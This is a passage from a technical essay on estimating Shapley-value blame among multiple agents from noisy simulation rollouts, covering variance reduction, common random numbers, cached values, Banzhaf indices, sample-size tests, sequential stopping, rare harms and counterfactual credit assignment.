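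Estimating every agent's blame costs more. An order takes n + 1 rollouts, of which each agent uses two, so the noise variance of each estimate is 2(n + 1)τ²/B. For 50 agents this is 102τ²/B, about 25 times the figure for a single agent. Using each rollout to update every agent's estimate, as Stratified SVARM does, reduces this considerably. If the investigator draws all coalition sizes equally often and compares the "with" and "without" averages size by size, the noise variance is about

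2(1 + 1/n) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) × τ²/B,

or 9.2τ²/B for 50 agents. The drawback of such methods was that they also pick up differences between coalition values, but this matters less when noise is the larger problem.

Repeating rollouts does pay if it is expensive to set up a new coalition, for example because the simulator has to load different policies. Let the setup cost a per coalition and each rollout cost b. For a fixed total cost, the variance is proportional to (a + bK)(σ² + 2τ²/K), which is smallest at

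K = √[(a/b) × (2τ²/σ²)].

For robot A, K is about 6 if setup takes as much compute as one rollout, and about 20 if it takes as much as ten rollouts. In the first case, using 6 rollouts instead of 1 reduces total compute by about a third. For a null agent, the formula gives an infinite K because one coalition would be enough, but an investigator who already knew the agent was null would not need to estimate its blame.

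### Noise that moves blame between agents

Suppose the investigator runs the order A, C, B with one rollout per coalition, and the only collision happens when only A and C are running. C gets a credit of 1 for causing the collision, and B gets −1 for apparently preventing it. This random outcome shifts blame from B to C without changing the total.

This happens because two agents that join one after the other share a coalition. Its outcome counts positively for the first agent and negatively for the second, so noise in it contributes −τ² to the covariance of their credits. Two given agents are neighbours in 2/n of all orders. Over M orders with one rollout per coalition, the covariance that noise creates between their estimates is therefore

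−2τ²/(nM).

The noise errors in two agents' estimates have a correlation of −1/n, which is small for a large team. But each agent's error is correlated this way with n − 1 others, so nearly all the noise cancels in the total. For 50 agents, the noise variances of the individual estimates add up to 100τ²/M, while the variance of the estimated total is only 2τ²/M. So, as with exact values, an accurate total is no evidence that the shares are accurate.

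The negative covariance also makes it harder to compare two agents. The noise variance of the difference between their estimates is (4τ²/M)(1 + 1/n), so for three robots it is a third larger than the sum of the two estimates' separate noise variances.

### Harms that need repeated rollouts

One rollout per coalition is enough only because blame is a weighted sum of expected harms, so an average of single outcomes has the right expected value. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* explains that this fails when a non-linear function is applied to an inner expected value, because the problem can't be rewritten as a single average.

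Suppose, for example, that a safety limit gives a coalition value 1 (harmful) if its collision probability exceeds 0.10, and value 0 otherwise. Only coalitions containing both robots A and B exceed the limit, so A and B each have a blame of 0.5. Replacing the true probability with the fraction of K rollouts that end in a collision gives the following expected estimates, no matter how many orders the sample contains.

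| Rollouts per coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With one rollout, the measured fraction is either 0 or 1, so applying the limit changes nothing and the Shapley estimates are those for the collision probability itself. Extra rollouts help most in coalitions whose risk is close to the limit, so A alone, with a risk of 0.06, needs more rollouts than C alone, with a risk of 0.02.

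Estimating a maximum of expected values causes a similar error. If the harm is the larger of the day-shift and night-shift risks, and both are 0.20, the estimate averages 0.36 with one rollout of each shift and still about 0.22 with a hundred of each. The best-response baseline takes the minimum over everything the absent agents could do, so its estimated risk is too low if the same rollouts are used both to choose the behaviour with the fewest collisions and to estimate that behaviour's risk.

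If the harm is a variance, a few repeated rollouts are enough. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, divide a simulator's output variance among its inputs, as Plischke and colleagues do. The value of a group of inputs can be the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed. To estimate it, an outer loop draws values for the fixed inputs, and an inner loop reruns the simulator with new values for the group. Song and colleagues use three inner runs, as does Bachoc in *Shapley effects*. The estimate is unbiased even with so few, because dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of inner runs removes the small-sample bias. Accuracy then depends on the number of outer draws. If the inputs are independent, *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives unbiased estimates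 for all d inputs from (d + 1)N runs, where N is the sample size. Evaluating N random orders of d agents with one rollout per coalition takes the same number of runs.

Most other non-linear harms have no such exact correction, so K has to grow with the budget. For a smooth function of the expected harm, the bias typically shrinks as 1/K. The squared bias is then of order 1/K² and the variance is of order K/B, so the K that minimizes their sum grows as the cube root of B. An investigator with eight times the budget should double K and sample four times as many orders.

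### Using the same random numbers

The two rollouts in a comparison don't have to be independent. With common random numbers, both coalitions face the same chance events, so a shift that is unlucky for one is usually unlucky for the other too. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs of runs as

(1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)],

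where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the change. A positive covariance reduces the variance, and a negative one would increase it.

Matching the random numbers works best for the robots if every shift with a collision would also have had one with more robots running. A's noisy contribution is then either 0 or 1, never −1. The total variance falls from 0.141 to 0.09, and 864 orders are enough instead of about 1,350. No matching can do better for A, since its real effect differs from shift to shift. The gain is much larger for C, because every pair of shifts has the same outcome with and without it, so a single order again gives its blame exactly. But if C's movements cause some collisions and prevent equally many others, the outcomes will often differ even when all the random numbers match.

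In public-health simulations, matching random numbers also helps most when the change being tested is small. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, simulated 100,000 people with and without a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. They compared fully matched random numbers with the usual practice of giving both runs the same seed. Full matching reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate the deaths prevented with a given accuracy 38-fold when the programme reached 10% of mothers, but only 3-fold when it reached 90%.

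The gain also fades as the effects of a change spread. In a simulation of a circumcision programme against HIV, estimating the infections averted after 5 years took 24 times fewer runs, but the reduction was only 2.3-fold for 20 years and 1.4-fold for 50. Replacing an agent's policy for a whole rollout is often a large change, and in a long rollout it can affect every other agent. So the smaller gains are a more realistic guide for agents that interact a lot.

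Reusing a seed often fails to match the random events between runs. A typical simulator takes random numbers in order from a single list. If a parked C draws none, the number that would have decided C's next turn goes to A's brakes instead, and every later event shifts too. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine that has no effect. The simulation draws one extra number per recipient to check whether the vaccine worked, which changes who gets infected later. Each run is still a valid rollout, so the estimates remain unbiased, but most of the covariance is lost.

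Klein and colleagues fix this by calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "robot A brakes at step 40", so that an event that occurs in both runs gets the same number regardless of what happened before. They note that existing simulators may need substantial rewriting to support this matching. The ineffective vaccine also suggests a test, which is to add an agent that draws random numbers but does nothing. If the outcome changes, the matching has failed, although an unchanged outcome doesn't prove that it works.

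Common random numbers are harder still to use with language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a system for finding which step of a language-model agent's run caused a failure, leaves them to later work because the contexts diverge. Once two conversations differ, the same random number may select unrelated words in each, and an event in one may have no counterpart in the other.

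### Subtracting luck

Another way to reduce noise is to correct each outcome for luck that the investigator can measure. Suppose the number of times a forklift crosses the aisle in a shift, W, has a known mean ω. A shift with unusually many crossings was probably more dangerous than average, so the investigator replaces the outcome Y with

Y − c(W − ω).

The correction averages zero for any constant c fixed in advance, so it creates no bias. A quantity used like W is called a control variate. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the best choice, c = Cov(Y, W)/Var(W), which multiplies the variance by one minus the squared correlation of Y and W. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

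*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to every random event in a poker game. It uses a value function, which estimates how well a player will do from any situation. After each card is dealt, it subtracts the estimated value of the new situation and adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt. It also treats the actions of players with known strategies as chance events, and averages over the hidden cards those players might have held. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any value function, as long as the probabilities are correct.

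In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same accuracy. An investigator who runs the agents in a simulator could do something similar, since a policy usually gives the probability of each action. A trained critic could serve as the value function. Its errors would then make the blame estimates less precise without biasing them, but they would cause bias if the critic replaced the rollouts.

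A poor value function can reduce variance much less than a good one. In a small poker game, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by more than 99% when the value function came from the same strategies that were playing. When one player instead called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%. In that case, using both players' known strategies gave a higher standard deviation (1.78 chips) than using only the first player's (1.44 chips). Shapley estimation is prone to this mismatch because a value function trained on the full group may predict badly for coalitions in which most agents follow the baseline.

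The method is also weaker when fewer strategies are known. Without any player's action probabilities, it can correct only for the cards, which reduced the standard deviation by just 18% in Texas hold'em. Teams that include people, or language models whose provider doesn't reveal action probabilities, have the same limitation.

Kim and Sandholm point out a more serious danger in choosing the value function after seeing the data, which voids the guarantee that any value function gives unbiased estimates. They tuned value functions on 10,000 published poker hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals. One function showed every player winning at an enormous rate, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. Others made the same players look like certain winners or certain losers. An investigator who tuned a value function on the rollouts under review could blame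 or clear almost any robot.

### Reusing stored values

Storing each coalition's value after the first lookup saves work and is harmless when the values are exact, but when they come from rollouts it can hide the error from random outcomes. Suppose the investigator runs each of the eight robot coalitions once and stores the outcomes, and the only collision happens with A and C running. Under these stored outcomes, A and C each have a Shapley value of 1/6 and B has −1/3. Sampling more orders brings the estimates closer to these wrong values. After 10,000 orders, C's estimated blame is about 0.167 with an apparent standard error of 0.004, although its true blame is zero.

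Shah's system avoids this by never reusing a coalition's value in a later order. Shah's reason is that storing values would give false confidence, which is true, but storing them doesn't generally "collapse the per-step marginal variance to zero". In the example, C's stored contribution is 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.139. Averaged over all possible stored outcomes, the variance of A's contributions would fall only from 0.141 to 0.103. It would be zero only if A's stored contribution were the same for every coalition.

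The standard error that the investigator calculates from those contributions goes to zero because the calculation divides their variance by a growing number of orders. The orders are independent draws, but reusing the stored outcomes adds no new evidence. With one stored rollout per coalition, the actual standard deviation of A's estimate never falls below 0.195.

Storing values is useful if the investigator keeps adding rollouts and calculates the error from those rollouts. With K rollouts of each of the eight coalitions, A's estimated blame has a variance of 0.038/K. Estimating it to within 0.02 at 95% confidence takes 366 rollouts per coalition, or 2,928 in total, compared with 5,400 when every order uses fresh rollouts. The total is lower because each coalition's rollouts are used for all three robots.

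In larger teams, a random order rarely repeats a mid-sized coalition from an earlier order, so only the values of the smallest and largest coalitions are worth storing. The empty coalition and the full group come up in every order, and an error in either value enters each agent's estimate divided by n. If 50 agents cause a harm with probability 0.20 and the investigator stores a single rollout of the full group, the resulting error in each agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.008, more than twice the average share of 0.0036 in the earlier example with 50 agents. Both coalitions therefore need many rollouts, as do the coalitions of size 1, n − 1 and n that Stratified SVARM looks up once at the start.

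### Random games and random orders

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, sample at two levels. Data providers, such as hospitals, each contribute a random selection of records. Once every provider has drawn its records, all coalition values are fixed, so the draw defines an ordinary game with exact Shapley values. Their basic method draws many such games, estimates the Shapley values in each from random orders of the providers, and averages the results. By linearity, the average over games is the Shapley value of the expected coalition values. For robots, a game could be one shift's complete set of random events, kept the same for every coalition.

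With G games and L orders in each, the variance of the estimate is

(V + s²/L)/G,

where V is the variance of the agent's Shapley value between games and s² is the average variance of its contributions within a game. This has the same form as the formula for repeated rollouts. If each order costs the same and starting a new game costs nothing, one order in each of many games is best. Jia and Pei's results agree with this. On data about wine quality, 10 games with 1,000 orders each gave a variance of 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, while 100 games with 100 orders each gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

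Estimating V itself requires more than one order per game, because the spread of the estimates between games includes sampling error of s²/L, which is large when each game has few orders. For the robots, V would help show whether A adds a little risk to every shift or is dangerous only on certain days, such as when a forklift is working in the aisle, since the average blame could be the same in both cases.

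When fresh data are scarce, Jia and Pei draw one pool of records per provider and create further games by resampling from it. This has the same weakness as storing a rollout, because more games cannot remove the error in the pool. On the wine data with 1,000 orders per game, going from 50 to 200 fresh games reduced the variance from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.4 × 10⁻⁵, while with resampled games it stayed at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. But with only 2,500 fresh records, enough for four fresh games, the pool reduced the variance by about 90%. So reuse can be worthwhile when new runs are scarce. Jia and Pei measure the error of the resampling method by repeating the whole procedure with new pools, since the spread of games from a single pool does not include the error in that pool.

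### A more stable index that does not divide the harm

The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, can be less sensitive to noise than the Shapley value. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued training images by their effect on a neural network's accuracy, which varies with the random seed used in training. They repeated the valuation five times with different seeds and compared the image rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out score.

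Wang and Jia attribute this to the very large weights that the Shapley value gives a few coalitions. An agent's contributions to the empty coalition and to the group of all the others each have weight 1/n, so noise in those values has a large effect. Wang and Jia define a safety margin as the smallest change in the coalition values that could reverse the ranking of two agents who differ on average by at least d at every coalition size. They measure a change by the square root of the sum of its squares over all coalitions. For ten agents, the margin is d for leave-one-out, 5.8d for Shapley and 16d for Banzhaf. For n agents, the Banzhaf margin is d × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any index they consider.

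The margin's exponential growth exaggerates the Banzhaf value's advantage. The number of coalitions also grows exponentially, so independent noise with variance τ² in each one has a typical total size of τ × 2^(n/2), which grows as fast as the margin. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee is for the worst case. If the investigator uses fresh rollouts to estimate one agent's score, the noise variance is 4τ²/B for both the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value.

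When the investigator wants scores for every agent, the Banzhaf value can be estimated with less noise than the Shapley value from the same number of rollouts. Each rollout's coalition includes each agent with probability one half, so every rollout helps estimate every agent's score, and about half of the rollouts contain any given agent. The noise variance is therefore about 4τ²/B for every agent. For 50 agents, the Shapley figures were 102τ²/B with random orders and 9.2τ²/B with the better method. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) also finds Banzhaf rankings more stable when the performance measure changes, but that is a change in what the scores measure rather than noise.

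The Banzhaf value can rank agents stably, but its scores may not add up to the total harm. It gives each of t agents 1/2^(t − 1) of any harm that requires all of them, so the shares add up correctly only if no interaction involves more than two agents. If ten agents are all needed for a disaster, each gets about 0.002 of the harm and together they get 0.02. The shortfall is larger for the hundred fishermen, because a random coalition of the other 99 almost never has exactly nine members. Each fisherman's score is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, although together they are certain to destroy the stock. Wang and Jia regard the correct total as inessential for ranking data, and it may also be inessential to an investigator who only wants to know which robot to inspect first, but it matters when the scores decide how much of the damage each owner pays for.

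Nor is the Banzhaf value always the most stable choice. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, study a family of indices that include each of the other players with probability w. The Banzhaf value has w = 0.5 and leave-one-out has w = 1. In their model, each player multiplies a coalition's noise by one random factor when present and by another when absent. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the most robust index has

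w = (variance when absent)/(variance when absent + variance when present).

The best w is 0.5 only when the variances are equal. If each added robot doubled the noise variance, the best w would be 1/3, which gives more weight to smaller, less noisy coalitions. But changing w can also greatly change the sum of the scores. With w = 0.1, each of the hundred fishermen scores 0.13, so the scores add up to 13 times the harm.

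## Sample sizes for telling harm from chance

An investigator usually estimates blame to make a decision, such as whether to retrain a robot or send it back to work. After 1,350 orders, C's estimated blame was still uncertain by about 0.021 either way, so a harmless robot could easily get an estimated blame of 0.01. The number of rollouts needed for a decision depends on what the investigator wants to establish.

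### Four questions and their tests

Let φ̂ be the average of an agent's credits over M random orders, with one fresh rollout per coalition. If each credit has standard deviation s, the standard error of φ̂ is s/√M.

A test's probability of giving a false yes is at most α, and its probability of missing a true yes is β, so its power is 1 − β. In the table, z(α) is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for 5% and 0.842 for 20%. The standard deviation of the difference between two agents' credits in one order is d.

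| Question | Answer yes if | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's blame above zero? | φ̂ > z(α) s/√M | [z(α) + z(β)]² s²/φ² |
| Is it below a tolerable level t? | φ̂ < t − z(α) s/√M | [z(α) + z(β)]² s²/(t − φ)² |
| Is agent i more to blame than j? | φ̂(i) − φ̂(j) > z(α) d/√M | [z(α) + z(β)]² d²/[φ(i) − φ(j)]² |
| Which k agents are the worst? | each of the k passes the previous test against each of the other n − k, with α and β divided by k(n − k) | the largest number for any such pair |

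Robot A's case shows why the formulas include z(β). With z(α) alone, the formula would give 39 orders. The threshold for accusing A would then be almost exactly its true blame of 0.10, so A's estimate would fall below the threshold about half the time. With z(β), the formula gives 88 orders, which lowers the threshold enough for the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time.

Clearing robot C takes far more. Its blame is zero and s² is 0.151, so showing that its blame is under 0.02, with α = 5% and 80% power, takes

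(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.151/0.02² ≈ 2,340 orders,

or about 9,350 rollouts with four coalitions per order, and half that if the investigator runs only the two that C's credit uses. If C's true blame were 0.01, clearing it would take four times as many orders, because the gap to the tolerable level would be half as wide.

An agent that the first test does not accuse may still be harmful. With 88 orders, the test would detect a blame of 0.02 only 12% of the time if the agent's credits were as noisy as C's. In the first test, α limits the chance of accusing a harmless agent, while in the second it limits the chance of clearing a harmful one.

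Heese and colleagues divided a regression model's accuracy among twelve inputs and added noise that raised each measured accuracy by 0.05 with probability 0.33. One input's true share was 0.000009. By the formulas above, it would take about 84 million contributions to show that this share is positive, but only 69 to show that it is below 0.01.

Common random numbers can also greatly reduce the number of sampled orders needed to clear an agent. Suppose that, with them, adding C never changes the outcome of a shift. If C's blame were 0.02 or more, adding C would turn a safe shift into a collision in at least 2% of orders. The chance of seeing no such change in 149 orders would then be at most 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%. So 149 orders without one are enough to clear C, and this calculation doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

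An agent C whose blame is near zero may still matter, because C could raise the risk in some coalitions and lower it in others. *SHAP-XRT* (2022), which explains machine-learning predictions, links an input's contribution in each coalition to a separate hypothesis test. Rejecting any one null hypothesis shows that the input matters in some context. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) tests whether a variable's Shapley value, a weighted average over coalitions, is zero. A test of that average is enough for dividing the damages, but an investigator who wants to know whether C ever matters needs tests on separate coalitions, with a correction for the number of tests.

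### Comparing agents

A's blame exceeds B's by only 0.02. Establishing this with random orders takes 5,441 orders, more than twice as many as clearing C of blame, partly because noise in a coalition's outcome often moves blame from one robot to the other.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, propose measuring all n agents against the same coalition. In each round, their method draws a coalition size from 0 to n with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. It compares the coalition's value with and without each agent, which takes n + 1 values per round. If two agents' contributions rise and fall together, the difference between them varies less, as with common random numbers, so the agents are easier to rank.

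The analysis assumes exact coalition values, but sharing a coalition also reduces the effect of outcome noise. If A and B are both outside the coalition, or both inside it, the shared outcome enters both contributions and cancels from the difference between them. If one is inside and the other outside, the shared outcome's noise counts double, but this happens in only a third of rounds.

An investigator who wants to compare only A and B can do better still. The difference between their Shapley values is the average of v(S with A) − v(S with B) over coalitions S of the other agents, with every size from 0 to n − 2 equally likely. So each sample needs only two runs of a random coalition of the others, one with A and one with B.

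| Method | Rounds | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 5,441 | 21,764 |
| One shared coalition per round | 2,954 | 11,816 |
| Swapping A for B | 1,466 | 2,932 |

These figures are for a one-sided test, so the investigator must have suspected A before seeing the data. Otherwise the test should be two-sided, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises each figure by about 27%.

The number of random orders needed to find the k agents with the most blame depends mostly on the gap in blame between the agents ranked k and k + 1. Identifying A and B as the two worst robots takes 630 random orders, because B's blame exceeds C's by 0.08. Identifying A as the single worst takes 9,247.

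### Testing many agents

The union bound also applies to tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 50 agents below 5%, the Bonferroni correction tests each agent at 5%/50 = 0.1%. This raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.09, so 80% power for each agent requires 2.5 times as many orders as without the correction. Ranking all 50 agents involves 1,225 pairwise comparisons, for which the correction requires 3.7 times as many orders.

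Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer agents. It compares the smallest p-value with α/n, the next smallest with α/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Certifying that all 50 agents are below the tolerable level requires no correction to α. The certificate is wrong if even one agent exceeds that level, but the investigator issues it only if every agent passes, and a harmful agent passes its own test at most 5% of the time. However, a single unlucky result blocks the certificate. To keep 80% power for the whole team, each test can wrongly fail an agent only 0.4% of the time, which takes about three times as many orders.

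### Stopping before the planned sample size

The formulas require a guess at the true blame, which the investigator doesn't know. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result avoids this guess but raises the false positive rate. A two-sided 5% test checked ten times at equal intervals gives a false positive 19% of the time, and with endless checking a false positive is certain.

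A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value. The investigator can therefore stop sampling at any time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to measure how well a program plays poker, and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Its correction for luck can change during the evaluation, as long as the correction for each hand is chosen using only information from before that hand. This rule prevents the investigator from tuning a value function on the same hands it will correct.

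One way to build such intervals is to divide α among successive periods, each twice as long as the last. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives period j = 0, 1, 2, … a fraction 6/[π²(j + 1)²] of α, and these fractions add up to 1. The study stops once the best option's interval no longer overlaps the others.

In the robot example, suppose the investigator looks only after 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 orders and so on, and uses these shares of α for the successive looks. A fixed plan able to detect a blame of 0.02 in A would take 2,177 orders. Because A's actual blame is 0.10, the first look, at 250 orders, detects it 99% of the time. The flexibility makes clearing C take longer than the 2,340 orders of the fixed plan. The chance of clearing it is at least 59% by 4,000 orders and at least 93% by 8,000.

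These figures still use the normal approximation, which fails when large contributions are rare. An empirical Bernstein bound does not need it. With probability at least 1 − α, the true blame exceeds the estimate by no more than

√[2V ln(2/α)/M] + 7r ln(2/α)/[3(M − 1)],

where V is the sample variance and r is the range of a credit. The second term keeps the interval from shrinking to nothing when every sampled credit is zero. For a fisherman who never came tenth in 35 orders, the upper limit is 0.25 instead of zero. Clearing C with this bound takes about 6,400 orders, compared with about 19,300 for Hoeffding's inequality. Both figures are for a sample size chosen in advance. For repeated looks, the investigator can again divide α among them.

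### Stopping once the ranking is certain

*SHAP@k* (2023) describes a simple rule for finding the k largest Shapley values, which is to sample until every player's interval, at confidence 1 − δ/n, is no wider than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, any player wrongly included is then within ε of the true kth value. This rule wastes samples on players who are clearly in or out of the top k, so the full method samples the two players, one on each side of the top-k boundary, whose intervals overlap most. It stops when no overlap exceeds ε.

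Stopping when an interval is narrow is usually safer than stopping when a result is significant, because the interval's width doesn't depend directly on which agent has the higher estimated blame. But for the fishermen, a width calculated from the sample variance can be zero at the first check, and sampling would then stop before it had produced any useful information.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking is correct without dividing the allowed error rate, α, among all pairs. Their test accounts for the apparent winner having been selected from the data. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test reduces to an ordinary comparison of the top two at level α/2. They tried it on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 predictions from each and repeating every estimate 50 times. The error rate never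 exceeded α. On data about credit applicants, however, the test could not confirm even the top-ranked input at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the predictions.

They also propose two methods that sample until the top k are certain. StableSHAP draws new samples only for pairs whose order is unclear. In one example it used just the initial 100 samples for the clear winner. For an unclear pair, it discards the old data and draws

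[z(α/2)/(estimated gap)]² × (sum of the two variances)

new samples for each player. This formula has no power term. Even if the estimated gap is exactly right, the new test succeeds only half the time, and the 10% buffer that Goldwasser and Hooker suggest raises this to about 54% for α = 5%. For 80%, the sample would have to double. Discarding the old data makes each retry independent, but each retry is also a new chance of error, so the total error for a near tie can exceed α after several attempts.

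Their other method, SPRT-SHAP, adapts Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If both hypotheses are fixed in advance and the null hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a probability α of ever exceeding 1/α. SPRT-SHAP instead uses whichever alternative best fits the data so far, so the guarantee no longer holds. For two players with equally precise estimates, α = 10% and β = 20%, the method amounts to repeatedly checking whether the usual test statistic exceeds 2.35. With unlimited samples, the statistic would eventually exceed 2.35 even if the two players were equally important. In the experiments, which limited the number of samples, the error rates stayed below α. An investigator who wants a guarantee should use confidence sequences.

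### Rare harm

Suppose the full group causes a harm with a small probability p, no coalition is riskier, and an agent's blame is a fraction f of p. A coalition with risk p has an outcome noise of almost exactly p, so the variance of one credit is at most about 2p. Substituting this and a blame of fp into the first formula gives

M = 2p z²/(fp)² = 2z²/(f²p), with z = z(α) + z(β).

For p = 1 in 10,000, α = 5% and 80% power, the test needs about 124,000/f² orders, where f is the agent's share of the harm. Detecting an agent responsible for half the harm takes about 495,000 orders, and detecting one responsible for a tenth takes 12.4 million. With two rollouts per order at one second each, the second case would take one computer 286 days. The ability to detect an agent's share depends on the number of harms observed. For a share of one tenth, the investigator needs to see about 1,200 harms on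 each side of the comparison.

With fewer rollouts, the investigator may see no harm at all. If N independent rollouts produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/N, so about 30,000 clean rollouts show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Clean rollouts can also limit an agent's blame, which is the average risk just after it joins a random coalition minus the average risk just before. The blame cannot exceed the average risk just after the agent joins, so if 30,000 rollouts of random coalitions it has just joined are all clean, its blame is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. But the agent could still be responsible for all of the remaining risk.

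Observing no harm in rollouts of the full group is enough only if adding agents never lowers the risk. Otherwise, a smaller coalition might be more dangerous than the full group.

Importance sampling makes rare harms more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a forklift crosses the aisle at a critical moment in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, and a tenth of those shifts end in a crash. The investigator simulates a crossing in half of all shifts and multiplies the outcome of each shift with a crossing by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated risk is still right on average, and its variance per rollout is about 530 times smaller than with ordinary sampling.

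Simulating crossings more often than they occur can hide a route to harm that the investigator didn't think of. Suppose crashes also happen without a crossing, in 1 of every 10,000 shifts, so that the true risk is about 2 in 10,000. If the investigator simulates crossings in 99.9% of shifts, only about 10 of 10,000 rollouts have none, and almost certainly none of those 10 ends in a crash. The estimate is then about half the true risk, its error appears small, and an agent that causes only crashes without a crossing looks harmless. Simulating crossings in only half of the shifts avoids this, because shifts without a crossing then have a weight of only about 2. In long rollouts with many altered events, the weight is a product of many ratios, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

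### Conduct and luck in a single event

Using more rollouts reduces the effect of luck on the average, but after an accident we may want to know whether the agents' conduct or bad luck caused that particular event. One approach is to keep the random events the same and change only the agents' actions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a coin toss adds 0 or 100 to the outcome and an agent's action adds 0 or 1. With independent runs, detecting the action's effect would take about 31,000 pairs by the formulas above. If both runs in a pair use the same toss, one pair shows the effect exactly.

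That "if" is an assumption about how chance works. At least three causal models fit robot C's collision rate, which is 20% whether C is active or parked, but they lead to different conclusions about a collision that happened while C was active.

| How chance decides the shift | Chance that parking C would have prevented the collision |
|---|---|
| The same draw decides the shift with or without C | 0% |
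| A separate, independent draw applies when C is parked | 80% |
| The draws that cause a collision with C active are all safe with C parked | 100% |

All three models predict the same collision rates, so more rollouts cannot show which is right. Choosing among them requires knowledge of the mechanism, such as whether the forklift driver reacts to C.

Published methods differ on this point. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume monotone noise, which leads to the first row if a whole shift counts as one random event. Li and colleagues assume the second row, because their method reuses the recorded outcome if the situation and action are unchanged and otherwise draws a new one. It would therefore give C substantial blame for this collision, although C's average over all shifts is zero. In the coin example, it would toss the coin again when the action changed, unless the toss were part of the starting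 state. An investigator without a defensible model can report bounds instead, as Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest. The bounds for C are useless because they run from 0% to 100%, but those for B run from 70% to 100%.

#### Splitting the effect of one action

The decomposition that Triantafyllou and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025 asks how a single action affected an outcome. In their main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. They estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. The method divides this effect as follows:

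1. Draw random events that are consistent with the recorded run.
2. Replay the run with the alternative action, letting the patient and both decision-makers respond. The change in the outcome is the total effect, 0.82.
3. Replay it with the original action, but make both decision-makers act from then on as they did in the second step. This gives 0.374, the part that works through their responses.
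4. Attribute the remaining 0.446 to the action's influence on the patient's condition.

The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. In each coalition, the members act as they would in the alternative run and the others repeat their recorded actions. The method divides the 0.446 among time steps, according to how much knowing the random events at each step would reduce the uncertainty. Almost all of the 0.446 goes to step 13.

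Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action, instead of all of it, if the clinician could not have foreseen the AI's responses. Their estimates use 100 draws of the random events, so an estimated probability of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.04.

They also simulated 600 failed treatments and selected the 8,728 alternative actions with an effect of at least 0.8. Measuring the clinician's and the AI's effects separately gave totals that were wrong by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to the correct total. The clinician's share fell as trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

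A second experiment shows that the method can miss the influence of an agent that only gives instructions. A language model planned deliveries for two robots, and the researchers made one robot pick up a different object. The planner responded with a new destination, but its share of the effect was zero because it could act only through the robot.

#### Skill against luck

Li and colleagues divide credit among one agent's successive actions instead of among several agents. They replace some actions in a recorded run with new draws from a baseline policy, simulate the consequences, and compute each action's Shapley value from the change in reward. A learning algorithm then uses these values in place of the original rewards.

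Their main experiment tests whether this helps an agent tell skill from luck. Each run has 100 steps, and the first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss at step 2 gives a reward of similar size half the time, whatever the agent does. The best strategy is to choose the skill branch and then the right last action. The researchers added random noise to every reward and trained each method 50 times per noise level. Training succeeded if the agent chose the best actions with probability above 0.9 for 200 runs in a row.

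Without noise, several of the ten competing methods did as well as the new method or better. With a noise standard deviation of 3, the new method succeeded more often than all of them, and its successful training runs were the fastest. Two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, failed.

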